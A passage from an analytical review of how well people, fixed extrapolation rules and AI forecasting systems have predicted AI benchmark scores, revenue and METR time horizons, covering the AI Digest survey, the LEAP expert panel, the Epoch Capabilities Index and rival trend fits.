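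The individual questions do not fit the explanation very well. FrontierMath was about a month old when OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record from 2% to about 24% during the survey. Respondents had almost no history to extrapolate, yet their FrontierMath forecast was one of their two best. For public concern they had a good series, because Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. Repeating the recent value would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast missed by 1.4. Some respondents set the series aside because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push concern up sharply.

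The same thing seems to have happened with Cybench. Epoch AI found that many of the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts did not extrapolate existing trends. Some said only that the tasks looked hard, without explaining how they arrived at a number. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This second argument was plausible and easy for anyone to use, but it made the forecasts worse.

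The starting value for Cybench was also wrong. The survey gave the record as 35% because AI Digest did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent forecast 62%, a rise of 1.11 in log-odds from 35%. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 71% and removed nearly half of the error.

Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost a factor of two. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The low baseline explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which from the correct baseline gives at most $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. Misreading the question was probably not the main problem either. Of the 33 people who gave reasons,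 nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to full-year revenue.

But the survey also included earlier figures, which pointed to faster growth than this. OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Two more periods of the same growth give $18.2 billion by December 2025. Anthropic's had risen from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and another year at that pace gives $6.3 billion. Even with no growth at xAI, the total is about $25 billion. This calculation was made in hindsight, and giving weight to OpenAI's slow growth between June and August 2024 would have produced a lower total. Still, a short and slightly out-of-date series was enough for a much better forecast than the median. The mistake seems to have been assuming that such growth had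 to slow down.

Respondents' general views about AI made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, with an average score of 0.059 against −0.014 on a scale where individual results ran from about −6 to 2, but the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). This is not very surprising, because someone can believe AGI is far away because they doubt that benchmark scores mean much, and still expect the scores to rise quickly. The survey also had few sceptics to compare, since 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040.

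### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends the same people five or six questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which had 339 expert participants: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answered.

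The Institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers, contributors to leading models and staff of well-known think tanks. It drew up lists of about 4,000 people, of whom 280 completed at least one survey, and found the remaining participants through recommendations and *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. Those who agreed to take part were more likely than invitees to have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk (about 28% compared with 14%), and less likely to work at a top AI lab (8% compared with 18%). Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that the overall results hardly changed.

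For most numerical questions, panel members give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. They see background information, a recent value and the rule the Institute will use to settle the question. The rule usually provides for at least three outside experts to decide if the data source disappears. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and everyone can win prizes based on proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the answers to one question about possible futures did not mean what the Institute first reported, but that question did not ask for a measured quantity.

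One panel member, Benjamin Todd, writes about AI and argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares LEAP's forecasts and his own with events up to October 2026. The table combines his figures with the Institute's.

| Question | Median forecast | Position so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
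| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

Only the last of these questions has reached its date, so the pattern is less certain than it looks. A forecast that a record will stand at 75% in 2030 can prove too low as early as 2026, but it cannot prove too high until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found the same deadline bias in yes/no questions. The median expert on the panel also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. If that forecast is much too optimistic, nobody can count it as an error yet. Any early tally of LEAP's errors will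 therefore contain too many underestimates.

#### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI systems on problems from programming contests, with a new set each quarter. In a LEAP survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the top AI score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, matching the forecast for 2030.

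Todd gives a different result, 53% by the end of 2025. The Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more, even if later problem sets prove harder. Todd's figure could be a score above that minimum, since eight correct answers out of 15 is 53%. It could also be a mix-up, because the best model scored 53% on the benchmark's *medium* problems at launch, when no model could solve a hard one. Both 33% and 53% are far above 14%.

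The small size of the test matters more than this discrepancy. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. When LEAP asked its question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Five successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%, and keeping the best score from any quarter favours lucky results. The experts' forecasts were too low, but a miss of 19 points or more on such a small test is weaker evidence than the same miss on a benchmark with hundreds of problems.

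#### Time horizons, revenue and work

A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest horizon recorded by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, was 1.5 hours when LEAP asked about it on 20 April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is above the public's forecast for the end of the year and just below the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts.

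The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies one doubling about every seven months for the rest of 2026. They also gave a median date of 2030 for a horizon of 8 hours, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take roughly two and a half to three years. Medians of separate questions need not be consistent, and few members may have believed in such a sharp slowdown. But a trend line through the data would have shown the mismatch. Superforecasters said 2028, so they expected faster progress than the experts on this question, the reverse of the usual pattern.

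LEAP's superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, though by less than the AI Digest respondents did. How serious their error was depends on when they answered, because that revenue was growing several-fold a year. Even *AI 2027*, which Todd calls an especially aggressive scenario, underestimated the largest company's September 2026 revenue.

LEAP's question about AI use at work shows how much a bad starting value can distort a forecast. LEAP told its members that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, a number from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Members forecast about 4% for the end of 2025, double the share they were given. The share reached 5.7%. If the midpoint is right, that was a rise of about 40%, so members overestimated the growth but still forecast too low a share.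 Since 5.7% lies within the range for November 2024, the share may not have risen at all.

One of LEAP's long-range questions may also resolve early. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, of which people have solved only one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd, who had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, notes that formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds, his forecast will have a Brier score of 0.86.

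### Why the survey did better than the panel on FrontierMath

The AI Digest respondents predicted FrontierMath's score a year ahead to within one point, while the forecasts LEAP's experts made half a year later now look far too low. Much of the difference comes from the dates, because AI Digest settled its question at the end of 2025, before the steepest part of the rise. In log-odds, the record score rose from −1.45 (19%) in April 2025 to −0.38 (40.7%) in December and 2.75 (94%) nine months later, moving about three times as far in 2026 as in the last eight months of 2025. The AI Digest respondents were not asked about 2026 and might have missed that year's rise too.

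Even so, the panel's short-run forecasts seem to have been too low. Todd forecast 32%, which he says was higher than most members' answers. He gives the date as the end of 2026, but LEAP's published FrontierMath forecasts are for the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. His forecast was 9 points too low if it was for 2025, and about 60 points too low if it was for 2026. In both cases, most of the panel was further from the result than the survey's median was.

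The two groups had seen different evidence. Survey respondents who answered after o3's announcement knew of a score of about 25%, which came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI later tested o3 and got 18.7% at most. LEAP therefore showed its members a record of 19%, held by a newer model, o4-mini, so anyone who remembered o3's announcement could think progress had stopped or reversed. LEAP also listed the scores of an older, smaller model, o3-mini, at each of three levels of difficulty, which work out to about 9% overall. By then some people felt they had made too much of o3. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post by an employee of the European AI Office, recalls that FrontierMath's lead mathematician had expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and argues that such reactions went too far.

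The LEAP members also had less reason to specialise than the AI Digest respondents, who had volunteered for a survey that was largely about benchmarks. LEAP chose its members for their standing in computer science, economics, business or policy, and the same survey also asked them about driverless cars and employment. The median expert took 44 minutes to complete the whole survey and spent perhaps eight of them on FrontierMath. Todd describes his own LEAP forecasts as rushed.

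Some of the survey's success was luck. Its median of 40% combines answers from before o3, which were much too low, with answers from after it, which were about 10 points too high. If AI Digest had opened the survey a month later, the median would probably have been near 50%. The reviewer who wrote up the results for Epoch AI had predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by December.

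A change to the benchmark makes the panel's error harder to measure. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revised version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. LEAP's question covers only Tiers 1–3, which have 295 problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If the problems change, LEAP's rules require the Institute to have models tested on the April 2025 version or to settle the question with outside experts. The 94% in Todd's comparison was probably measured on the revised problems. Not every error makes an answer key wrong, but if more than a quarter of the original answers were wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would still score below 75% on the old version. The experts clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve at this kind of mathematics, but it isn't certain that their forecast has failed under the question's rules.

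### Todd's account of his errors

Todd says his forecasts were too low mainly because he often set them about halfway between the slower trend in AI capabilities before 2024 and the faster trend since then. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, but it continued.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a quantity used to double every eight months and has recently doubled every four. Over the next two years, the old trend gives an 8-fold increase and the new one a 64-fold increase. A forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale is about 23-fold, roughly a third of what happens if the new trend holds. Such a forecast may still be reasonable, because a forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely should have a median somewhere between them, with a range wide enough to include both. The median will then be wrong whichever trend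 holds, and because the same trend drives many benchmarks, it will be wrong in the same direction on all of them. To show that Todd reasoned badly, one would need evidence available in early 2025 that the faster trend was more likely.

He also found a simpler error, which anyone can correct whatever they think about AGI. He had treated a two-point rise from 10% to 12% as comparable to one from 2% to 4%. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Log-odds give nearly the same result at these low scores, with increases of 0.71 for 2% to 4% and 0.81 for 10% to 20%, but only 0.20 for 10% to 12%.

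Todd's scoring of his own forecasts deserves some caution. He chose which forecasts to discuss and reports on five, although a single LEAP survey asks five or six questions. He says three were inside his intervals and two were much too low. If these are the 25th-to-75th percentile ranges that LEAP collects, each should contain the answer only half the time, so three out of five is what a well-calibrated forecaster would expect. Two of the three he counts as successes were also forecasts for the end of 2026, which was more than two months away when he wrote.

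Todd says that he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. His forecasts for the 80% time horizon and AI revenue will give a better idea of whether the corrections helped. He predicted a time horizon of 6 hours, which means a doubling every four months from LEAP's starting value, and he considers this on track. He also predicted $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, but he thinks this may have been too optimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic were together at $100 billion in July, so their revenue would have to more than double in five months unless other companies make up much of the difference.

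## Extrapolating benchmark trends by a fixed rule

Todd's errors came from decisions about how to extend a line. A forecaster can make those decisions in advance by writing down a rule, and then accept whatever number it produces. The rule must specify a scale for the scores, which models to include, and what goes on the horizontal axis, usually release date or training compute. The forecaster then fits a curve and reads off its value at a later date. Anyone who applies the rule to the same dataset gets the same forecast, and researchers can backtest the rule to see how large its errors would have been. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, neither individual forecasters nor their median clearly beat a trend rule, but only four of the 38 resolved questions were about AI test results.

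### Choosing a scale

Using a log-odds scale corrects the mistake Todd found in his own forecasts, because a rise from 2% to 4% is much larger on that scale than one from 10% to 12%. At low scores, log-odds behave almost like ordinary logarithms, so doubling a score adds about the same amount wherever it starts. Near the top, halving the number of mistakes also adds about the same amount wherever it starts. The scale is symmetric, so a rise from 80% to 90% is exactly as large as one from 10% to 20%.

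The choice of scale can matter more than the data. Suppose the record on a benchmark was 10% last year and is 20% today. The table shows the results of extending a straight line through these two points on three different scales.

| Scale | In one year | In two years | In three years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Logarithm of the score | 40% | 80% | 160% | 320% |
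| Log-odds | 36% | 56% | 74% | 86% |

Extending a straight line through the logarithms of benchmark scores soon gives scores above 100%. Logarithms suit quantities without a ceiling. Epoch AI, for example, takes logarithms of METR's time horizons because progress on them is then roughly linear. For benchmark scores, most researchers use log-odds or something close to it. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, in ordinary percentages, which rises slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near the top.

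Extending a straight line in log-odds can still give a bad forecast. On MATH, a line through the two record scores known in July 2022 overshot the next year's result by 25 points. The rule also needs a floor and a ceiling, which are not always 0% and 100%. Guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options per question, and errors in an answer key can make 100% unattainable.

### Backtests

Early studies tested how well results on some tasks and models predict results on others. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) used past results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, to find a small set of tasks as informative about new model families as BIG-bench Hard, an existing selection three times the size. This is possible only if results on different tasks tend to rise and fall together.

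David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related BIG-bench scores to training compute. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen found that compute could predict the aggregate score but not performance on individual tasks. Pimpale and colleagues then compared six extrapolation rules.

Two of the six rules fit a sigmoid directly from release date or compute to benchmark score. The other four fit a straight line from date or compute to a measure of general ability, then a sigmoid from that measure to the benchmark score. One such measure is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

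Compute must be adjusted before it can be used as an input, because developers often train a small model on more text than would be efficient so that they have a model that is cheaper to run. Following Owen, Pimpale and colleagues estimated how well such a model should predict text, given its size and training data, and then calculated the least compute that could have achieved the same result.

Their backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each rule to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. They scored only the predictions for frontier models, those that no earlier model (or, for the compute rules, no model with less compute) had beaten. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, an average that gives large errors extra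 weight.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best rule used only the release date of the model it was predicting and the scores of earlier models, and it was typically off by about 8 points. But there were few frontier models, and some of the test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues compared the six rules with each other but not with a forecast of no change, which might also have come within 8 points over such short periods. The backtest therefore gives some reason to prefer one rule to another, but shows little about how well any of them predicts a year ahead.

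### A forecast for early 2026

The same researchers published forecasts for January 2026. They used release date and Elo because companies no longer disclose training compute for most frontier models, while nearly all have Elo ratings. They made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. One assumed a simple *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The other used the best publicly reported results. Scaffolds make a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified problems with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

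The paper appeared in February 2025, just after AI Digest's survey closed, and covers three of the same benchmarks, so we can roughly compare a fixed rule with human judgement. Most of the scored forecasts so far have lacked such a comparison. The results are those Epoch AI reported for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Rule, simple scaffold | Rule, best public results | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
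| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The results are the best scores by any system, so they should be compared with the forecast from the best public results. On both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the rule's errors were only slightly smaller than the survey respondents'. Epoch AI had noted that many respondents did not extrapolate trends on Cybench. Judging by this rule, extrapolating would have raised the respondents' forecast by only 4 points, when it was 20 points too low.

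The respondents did far better on RE-Bench. The rule used METR's scores for only eight models, and METR had not put much effort into getting the best performance out of them. Pimpale and colleagues warned that the forecast might be too low for this reason, and that their data came almost entirely from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their central estimate for reaching the human expert's score of 1 was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed that score by the end of 2025, although on only five of the seven tasks. That date is inside the interval, but the interval is almost eight years wide, so this is a weak test of the forecast.

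Three benchmarks are too few to show whether people or rules forecast better in general. Respondents may have done better on RE-Bench because they could consider news that the rule did not use, such as the announcement of o3.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Saturation limits how far anyone can extend the trend on a single benchmark, and a harder replacement has no history. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Their equation is

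score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns log-odds back into a score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

An early model and a recent one may have no benchmark in common, but models released between them have scores on both old and new benchmarks, which links the whole series. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. The scores alone do not determine the units. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope gives the same predictions, as does adding a constant to all the capabilities and difficulties. The researchers therefore gave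 WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

The equation includes neither dates nor compute, but the estimated capability of frontier models rises roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A difference of 0.55 units is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line for three years adds about 1.65 units and takes the frontier to around 4.4 in October 2028.

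Release date may have worked better than compute in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues because it reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs. Ho and colleagues estimate that improvements in training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, though their estimates for different families of models range from no improvement to a factor of 50.

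#### How sensitive the projection is

To test the method, Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen an unfavourable date, just before reasoning models arrived, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. A small error under those conditions is encouraging, but the test covers only one year.

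The projection to 2028 depends heavily on how much past data the line is fitted to. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to bend once, the best fit had the bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. Three more years of growth would add 1.1 units at the older rate and 2.1 at the newer one. The single line's projection falls between these, much as Todd's forecasts fell between a slow trend and a fast one. A fixed rule doesn't remove Todd's problem, because someone still has to decide whether to include the older data.

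Their test cannot settle whether the pace of progress changed. In simulations with realistic noise, it usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. In the real data, the rate changed by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, just under the threshold of 2 that they had set for detecting an acceleration.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

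Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

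These scores are an early check on the three-year projection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the original scale and 20 points apart on the index, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The projection implies a gain of about 14 points over the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra. The actual gain was 16, well within the confidence interval. The check is approximate because Epoch AI changed its statistical method in 2026. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

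A single number also does not show differences between skills. Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software version, on which Fable 5.1 scores 167. Ho and colleagues had already found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images.

To predict a benchmark score, forecasters have to convert the index back using that benchmark's difficulty and slope. These are hardest to estimate for a new test on which every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests, and note that Owen found prediction especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve. The index would therefore have been of limited help in forecasting MATH scores in 2021, when the record was 6.9%.

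It is also unclear what 4.4 units would mean in practice. Ho and colleagues convert their projection into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons extrapolated from index scores greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. A projection of the index itself can be accurate even if he is right.

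### Automated forecasters

Curve fitting works only on questions that have a data series to extend. Language models can apply explicit, data-based methods to a much wider range of questions by searching for relevant figures, working out how often similar events have happened, and stating a probability. Their accuracy is evidence of how well such methods can forecast.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) measures how much access to information improves forecasts. Its 287 questions concern past events in nine fields, from finance to weather, and the forecasting systems can search only material published before each forecast date. The researchers ran eight models with and without search. Search improved every model, by an average of 3.4 points on the Brier Index, a 0–100 version of the Brier score on which higher is better. The best systems were about as accurate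 as the market consensus when they could search, but all eight were less accurate than the consensus when they couldn't. This is close to a test of Epoch AI's explanation of its survey results, though it uses models instead of people, and search supplies news and other people's opinions as well as data.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on events that have not yet happened. Its *dataset questions* come automatically from published series, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Its *market questions* come from prediction sites and more often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had matched superforecasters on dataset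 questions in May, and by July a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first AI system to rank above their median on market questions.

Progress was again faster than forecasters had expected. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat this benchmark by 2028, the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. However, these forecasts were about beating the benchmark, which is not quite the same as reaching parity. For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data did not reveal a difference, but there may still be one.

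Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, so the Institute has to use a statistical adjustment to compare people and machines that answered different questions. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which experiments have found to be more accurate. The Institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. An earlier Good Judgment post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, relays the concern that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat a fixed target by luck.

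Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test judgement. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can approach with temperature data. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Market prices are public data, but they are other people's forecasts, so the accuracy of a system that copies them is little evidence of how well it could forecast from facts alone.

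Metaculus's tournaments avoid some of these problems. Professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so the systems can't copy them. Metaculus compares the median or average forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten best systems. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points over 99 questions in spring 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026, reported a lead of 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

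The spring results also hint slightly that the systems are strongest on numerical questions, where they beat the professionals by 3.47 points. They did worse than the professionals on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that the machines' main advantage is that they can base almost every step on historical frequencies and detailed analysis, and the results would fit that view. But there were only 21 numerical questions, and Metaculus puts little weight on the breakdown.

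None of these tests isolates questions about AI progress. Artificial intelligence was one of 17 categories in Metaculus's spring tournament, so it would have supplied about six of the 99 questions if the categories were equal in size. Forecasts about AI policy also often depend on a condition, such as a government restricting large training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

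## What outsiders found when they reanalysed published data

If researchers publish the measurements used to extend a trend, others can refit the trend with a different method and check how much of it still holds. The most closely examined series in AI forecasting is METR's record of time horizons, which the scenario *AI 2027* used to estimate when programming would be automated.

### From task times to a trend

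METR first measures how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original suite of 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing stock trades takes eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and set a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finished in 30 minutes and another in two hours counts as one hour. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

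Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls with task length along a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task and σ turns log-odds into a probability, as in the equation behind Epoch AI's index. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off. With natural logarithms, a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86, a model should complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

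The second step puts the horizons in order of release date and fits a straight line to their logarithms:

log₂ h = a + d/T,

where d is the release date in days and T is the doubling time. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, or one every 193 days. Using all the frontier models in between, Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They trust this slope more than any single horizon, because a suite whose long tasks happened to be easy would raise every model's horizon together.

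*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results and links to its code and raw data, explains that a model with a 50% horizon of two hours does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The page also explains that a horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended.

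### A plateau that did not arrive

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fitted METR's results as well as exponential growth did. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 frontier models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. They put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared, whereas METR's own sigmoid fit had put it far in the future.

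They also proposed a reason for a slowdown. In their second model, a horizon is the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)).

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the extra ability from training it to reason step by step, and each follows its own sigmoid over time. Base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. Because the abilities multiply, a new one can keep total growth looking exponential while an older one levels off. For a simplified version with evenly spaced sigmoids, Ge and colleagues proved that growth continues until the last sigmoid passes its inflection point and then stops. Whether AI plateaus therefore depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, a question they left to others.

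Their measure of fit was the mean squared error in the horizon itself. Taking square roots turns it into a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 5 minutes |
| Two abilities, both sigmoids | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Two abilities, flexible curves | 23 minutes |
| Two abilities, both exponentials | 54 minutes |

The comparison favors the sigmoid for reasons that have little to do with how well it forecasts. It scores errors in minutes, which rewards a close fit to the last few models and nearly ignores the first few. An error of five minutes is tiny for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was almost three hours, but it is 150 times GPT-2's whole horizon. METR had fitted its line to logarithms, which give a doubling in 2019 the same weight as a doubling in 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this difference makes the comparison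 unfair. They also warned that their curves had more adjustable parameters than METR's and that every error in the table is in-sample, meaning they measured it on the same models they used to fit the curves. They called a plateau a plausible alternative and did not claim to have refuted METR.

Later models provide a good test of the single sigmoid, which levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimates around June 2025, the time of the inflection point, were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, which puts the ceiling at roughly three and a half hours. In December 2025, before the paper came out, METR published a higher horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though the interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. It added estimates of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May.

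METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the single sigmoid's ceiling rises by the same percentage, it is a little over five hours, about the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's horizon is far above that ceiling, so the single sigmoid was wrong within a few months.

The two-part model is harder to reject, because its plateau was not due until after June 2026. Until the beginning of July, its forecasts were nearly the same as those of METR's exponential, which gives a time horizon of between five and six hours when extrapolated from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes. Mythos Preview's time horizon was about three times as long, so both forecasts were too low. METR's next large set of measurements came in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)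 presented new evaluations with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This counts against a plateau in the autumn of 2026, at least for tasks that a program can score. The models did much worse on tasks that need judgement, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

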